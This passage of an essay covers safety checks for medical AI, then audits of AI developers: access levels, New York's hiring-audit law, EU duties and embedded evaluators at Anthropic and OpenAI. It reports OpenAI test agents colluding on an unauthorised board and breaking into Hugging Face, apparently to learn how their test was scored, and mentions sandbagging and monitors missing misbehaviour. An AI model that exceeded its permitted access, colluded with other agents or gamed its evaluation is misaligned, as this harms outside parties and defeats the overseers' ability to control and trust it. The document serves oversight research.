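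The method also assumes that a team can list the failures and that the scores stay roughly stable. These assumptions are reasonable for an infusion pump with a few hundred parts, but a language model can write a bad letter in too many ways to list. An update to the model could raise the occurrence score for missing allergies from 3 to 6, which would double the product of the scores. The detection score can change even without an update, if doctors read the letters closely in the first week and skim them by the tenth.

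Data from use can show whether the estimated probabilities of harm were right and whether the safeguards work. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began writing a monitoring plan for each of its algorithms in 2024, including an analysis of risks and hazards. The many possible failures of an AI system are easier to manage if the team starts with harm to the patient. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment. With hazards defined this way, a team can ask what could lead to each one, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, without having to imagine every possible output.

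### The clinician as the last barrier

Many medical AI products only give advice, on the assumption that a qualified person will stop a dangerous suggestion. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of two treatments before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

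The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the error but takes time on a real ward. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it. The 19 doctors with eye-tracking data looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but not at the AI's explanations or the patient's chart. They seem to have noticed that a dose was odd without going back to check why.

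The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system in live care. A third of the advice was unsafe, which would keep doctors alert. If only 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who rejected safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as before would stop 83 unsafe recommendations, miss 17 and reject 2,871 safe ones. After rejecting about 35 safe recommendations for each unsafe one, they might well start to object less often.

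A newer experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), used subtler errors. It began with a system whose advice was better overall than doctors' original decisions but significantly worse for complicated patients. In the experiment, 228 US critical-care physicians received such advice for six complex decisions. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice did so in 42.9%. The physicians corrected many of the system's errors, but by the study's measure they still did not choose the best treatment in over 40% of cases.

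Clinicians catch some AI errors but not all, so a safety case that assumes they will catch every one is wrong. Ong and colleagues suggest copying how aviation keeps pilots able to take over. In the European Union, pilots spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Doctors could rehearse cases in which the AI fails, do a minimum amount of work without it, and occasionally have it withdrawn without notice. These measures don't protect patients who use AI products without a clinician. The FDA is considering whether such products carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge the advice.

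### Consent and ethics review

Informed consent assumes that patients know what is about to happen, understand the main risks and can refuse. Hospitals often fall short of this already, for instance when a frightened patient signs a long form just before an operation. They also seldom ask patients to consent to the use of ordinary software.

Refusing to be subject to an AI system can be impossible or pointless. A patient can ask a ward not to run a sepsis alert on her records, but nurses will still leave her bedside to answer alerts about other people. In Copenhagen, emergency callers did not know that an AI system was listening, and someone reporting a cardiac arrest has no time to read a consent form. For systems that affect a whole ward or city, public notice and a decision involving patient representatives are more realistic than individual consent.

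An ethics committee normally reviews a fixed research plan for a limited period. An update can undermine that approval because, as *Compliance-by-Design* points out, a change that looks minor in the code may alter the system's purpose or make it different from what patients thought they had agreed to. A committee could borrow the idea of a change plan and state in advance which updates need a new review. Ethics review also depends on a project counting as research. US federal rules mainly cover federally funded research and studies of regulated medical products, so a company that tries a new chatbot on a random group of users usually doesn't need a committee's permission.

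### What regulators are considering

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to over 1,250 in July 2025 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). On September 30, 2025, the agency asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The American Hospital Association thinks existing approval routes leave gaps in monitoring devices that change, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

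The discussion paper of August 18, 2026 went further. It contains 26 questions, by Lenz's count in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), and the FDA took comments until October 19. The agency says the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Patients might benefit sooner, and no developer can test every conversation in advance. But the agency would then rely more on post-market monitoring, which is the weaker half of the medical model. The reporting database misses much of what matters about AI. Craig Deckard says that pharmaceutical experts told Microsoft that post-market tests do not always happen even when regulators require them, because the incentives favour getting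 to market and regulators have limited resources.

The exchange would be safer if the manufacturer first had to prove that its monitoring worked. During a silent trial, an independent team could plant 100 known errors and count how many the monitoring caught. Approval could also expire unless results from real use arrived on time. RAPS describes a step in this direction, a proposal to certify clinical generative AI, perhaps through a national review board that could also withdraw the certificate.

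Article 72 of the EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests dividing this work into technical, clinical and organisational monitoring. Clinical monitoring would include how often physicians override the system, and organisational monitoring would include staff training and use outside the approved purpose.

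### Outside the clinic

AI in hospitals has advantages that other AI lacks. Patient records often show what happened to the patient afterwards, the users are trained professionals, and a regulator can refuse to approve a product. Where these conditions hold, randomised trials, silent trials, staged introduction and root cause analysis transfer well, and change plans and pooled surveillance can work with some effort. Approving a product for one specific purpose and relying on voluntary reports are much weaker, at least for general-purpose models.

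An employer that screens applicants with AI seldom learns how the rejected ones would have performed. It can still run randomised tests, as software companies routinely do, but it has to choose an outcome that matters to the people affected. OpenAI's small test of the flattering GPT-4o measured what users liked, while a medical trial would have measured whether they were better off. Root cause analysis may work even better for a programming agent than for a hospital tool, because the log can contain every command the agent ran. The person using a chatbot for legal or financial advice is a weaker last barrier against errors than a clinician, because that person often has no training and is also the one harmed if the advice is wrong.

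Cybersecurity may be a better model than medicine for reporting faults in AI systems. Craig Deckard points to coordinated disclosure, in which independent researchers look for flaws and report them to the company that can fix them, sometimes for a reward. She suggests this practice may have developed partly because software was tested less before sale. Coordinated disclosure gives outsiders a reason to search for faults, whereas reports in a medical system mostly come after someone has been harmed.

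Medicine also has little experience with deliberate attackers. People who want to misuse an AI model study its safeguards and adapt, whereas a drug's side effects do not change because someone has read the trial results. A year of harmless use is therefore weaker evidence about the next year for an AI model than for a drug. Approval before sale also does not cover risks inside the company that built the model, which METR prefers to compare with the risks of dangerous pathogens.

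## Who gets access to audit and what follows from the findings

An outsider can look for risks inside an AI company only if the company gives them access. Hospitals and employers that use AI can also refuse an audit, unless a law or contract requires them to cooperate. What the organization agrees to show limits how much an audit can establish, and whether anything changes afterwards depends on who has to act on the findings.

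### Three levels of access

An auditor who sees only outputs can prove that a failure is possible, and can use pairs of matched requests to reveal unequal treatment. But the auditor usually can't explain the failure or tell how often real users run into it.

With partial access, auditors also see material that the company has selected. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of the company's models and versions with fewer safeguards. Some testers could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This helps them detect deliberate underperformance that the model's answers alone might not reveal.

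Partial access can also mean reading documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. A reviewer with this kind of access can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but the company chooses which evidence to include.

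An auditor with full internal access can see roughly what an employee can, including code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to the people who do the work. Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alert reports good results from three hospitals. An auditor who can see only the alert's outputs could test it on invented patients, and one with partial access could recalculate the three results. Only an auditor with full access could discover that the vendor left out a fourth hospital, where the alert did badly.

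Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outsiders this much access to the companies that build the most capable models. It cites the risks of internal use and evaluation awareness, along with risks that depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, some depend on whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

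Full access to a developer does not give an auditor access to the places where its system is used. Obermeyer's team needed a hospital's patient records to find the bias in the care-management algorithm, and an auditor at the developer could have read all of the code without finding it.

### Do auditors need independence and power?

Audits can matter even when the auditors are not independent or nobody has to act on the findings. Amsterdam's city government tested its own welfare model and abandoned it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Obermeyer's team was independent but had no power over the maker of the algorithm it studied, yet the maker confirmed the bias and helped to reduce it.

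Reviewers without a veto have influenced AI companies too. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested whether an attacker could retrain them to reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. Outside assessors reviewed the test method. OpenAI changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

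METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. It published one review of the version it first received and another covering the changes it expected in the public version. Readers could therefore see what the company wrote before and after criticism.

In all of these cases the organisation under review was willing to listen, which makes them a poor test of the auditor's independence or power to compel action. Independence matters most when the organisation would prefer not to know what the audit finds, and the power to compel action matters most when acting is expensive. Laws that make audits compulsory provide a better test because they also apply to organisations that would never have volunteered.

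### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 meets its duties under that law once it publishes the figure and tells candidates, though it may still be breaking ordinary discrimination law.

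In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that description, and outsiders can't easily check. An employer with an embarrassing audit result therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

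The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved.

New York's law requires independent auditors but has produced few visible audits. Nobody has to act on a bad score, and hardly anyone checked whether the audits took place until the comptroller stepped in.

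### How many hospitals check their AI tools

US hospitals have no comparable general duty to audit the predictive models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own patients' data to evaluate the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias.

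These answers are self-reported and include checks made once and never repeated, so they give at best an upper limit on how many hospitals kept measuring at that time. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system, or had built their own models. Small independent hospitals, whose patients may differ most from those the model was developed on, were therefore less likely to check for that difference.

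### Duties in Europe and a pledge in Washington

After a high-risk AI system is sold, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to collect data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

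The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Once the duties start, the company that sells the system will do the measuring. Authorities can investigate afterwards, but neither article requires an independent auditor to visit the hospital or the employer.

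In the United States, the largest developers have made a promise instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because the Accord is voluntary, a signatory that picks a lenient auditor or ignores a strict one risks its reputation but can't be fined under it.

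### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking ability broke into its systems. METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

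OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, not counting the agents' own reasoning and commands. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

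Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote more bluntly after publication that the AI analysts' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the team lacked good ways to understand what a large group of cooperating agents was doing and why.

These admissions affect some findings more than others. If an AI analyst flags a message in which one agent recruits another, a person can read the message and check, but nobody will know to look for a message the analyst missed unless people also read a random sample of what it didn't flag. The investigation is therefore better evidence for what it found than for the absence of anything else. It is still useful, because without it the public would have had only the accounts of the two companies involved.

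### METR inside Anthropic

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that day to match the proposal. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

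Anthropic employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

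METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

The first large result came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

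For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is hard to reconcile with the "narrow" categories in the October announcement, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR used its right to say what was missing by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know how much was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

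The assessment also suggests why the access was useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording matched the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative, and nobody could have discovered the company's doubts by prompting Claude.

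### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI presented its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement as saying that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, and each group's access depends on its task.

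Apollo is asking whether models try to undermine the people who are supposed to control them. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. It has not happened during internal use.
4. If a model planned it, the model's reasoning would give it away.

Checking the third claim requires records of real use inside the company, so this part of Apollo's work is a field audit. The second claim could be settled in a laboratory.

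METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns.

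The arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
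| Staff | Can share information freely outside three categories | Approved staff; others only after OpenAI is told | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | Narrow categories as announced, any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

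Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep Apollo from publishing findings that rest only on people's memories, such as a manager's spoken warning that nobody wrote down.

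The new terms are more generous than OpenAI's practice a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now controls its own text, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it may not publish results about internal-only models, so part of the old restriction remains. Outside evidence is scarcest for these models because no customer or journalist can try them. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

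### What the critics object to

The most common complaint is that OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". She said none of the groups could read Slack, where staff message one another.

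Her objection is strongest for hazards that nobody has named yet. An assessor with a list of claims to check can ask for the relevant records, but won't learn from them that engineers have been joking for weeks about a monitor that keeps crashing. An employee who has to be on an approved list may also hesitate to mention it.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can seek formal statements about what they have learned informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited, but clearly falls short of Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. He is still glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners.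 That seems fair, at least for a pilot. A bigger test is whether OpenAI widens the access in early 2027, when it and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment.

Anthropic's critics worry more about the number of auditors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its scheme to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those examiners work in whole teams with decades of practice. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and may spend most of their time keeping up with it. The Hugging Face investigation had the same problem on a smaller scale. Asking narrow questions is one way to deal with it, which favours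 OpenAI's approach, provided the assessors choose the questions.

The comparison with banks also fails because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its examiner. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. These rules remove the crudest conflicts, but an evaluator may still worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. Mowshowitz regards Goodfire's role as close to contract work, and he relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

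### Who has to act

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising alarms.

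Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee. But Transluce lists no finding that would oblige OpenAI to pause a model or even to respond publicly. The committee will receive the complete report and can decide what to do.

Courts offer a slower remedy, which comes after the damage. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. A lawsuit can, however, force a company to hand over documents that no voluntary agreement covers, including internal messages.

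A company could commit itself earlier by agreeing, before the assessors arrive, what it will do if they find certain failures. The hypothetical electricity supplier did this when it promised to send all messages about medical equipment to a human after a single failure. OpenAI and METR could, for example, plant 100 known cases of misbehaviour in the training records and agree that if the monitors miss more than ten, OpenAI will stop using the model internally until the monitors are fixed. OpenAI would then have accepted the consequence before anyone knew which result would be inconvenient.
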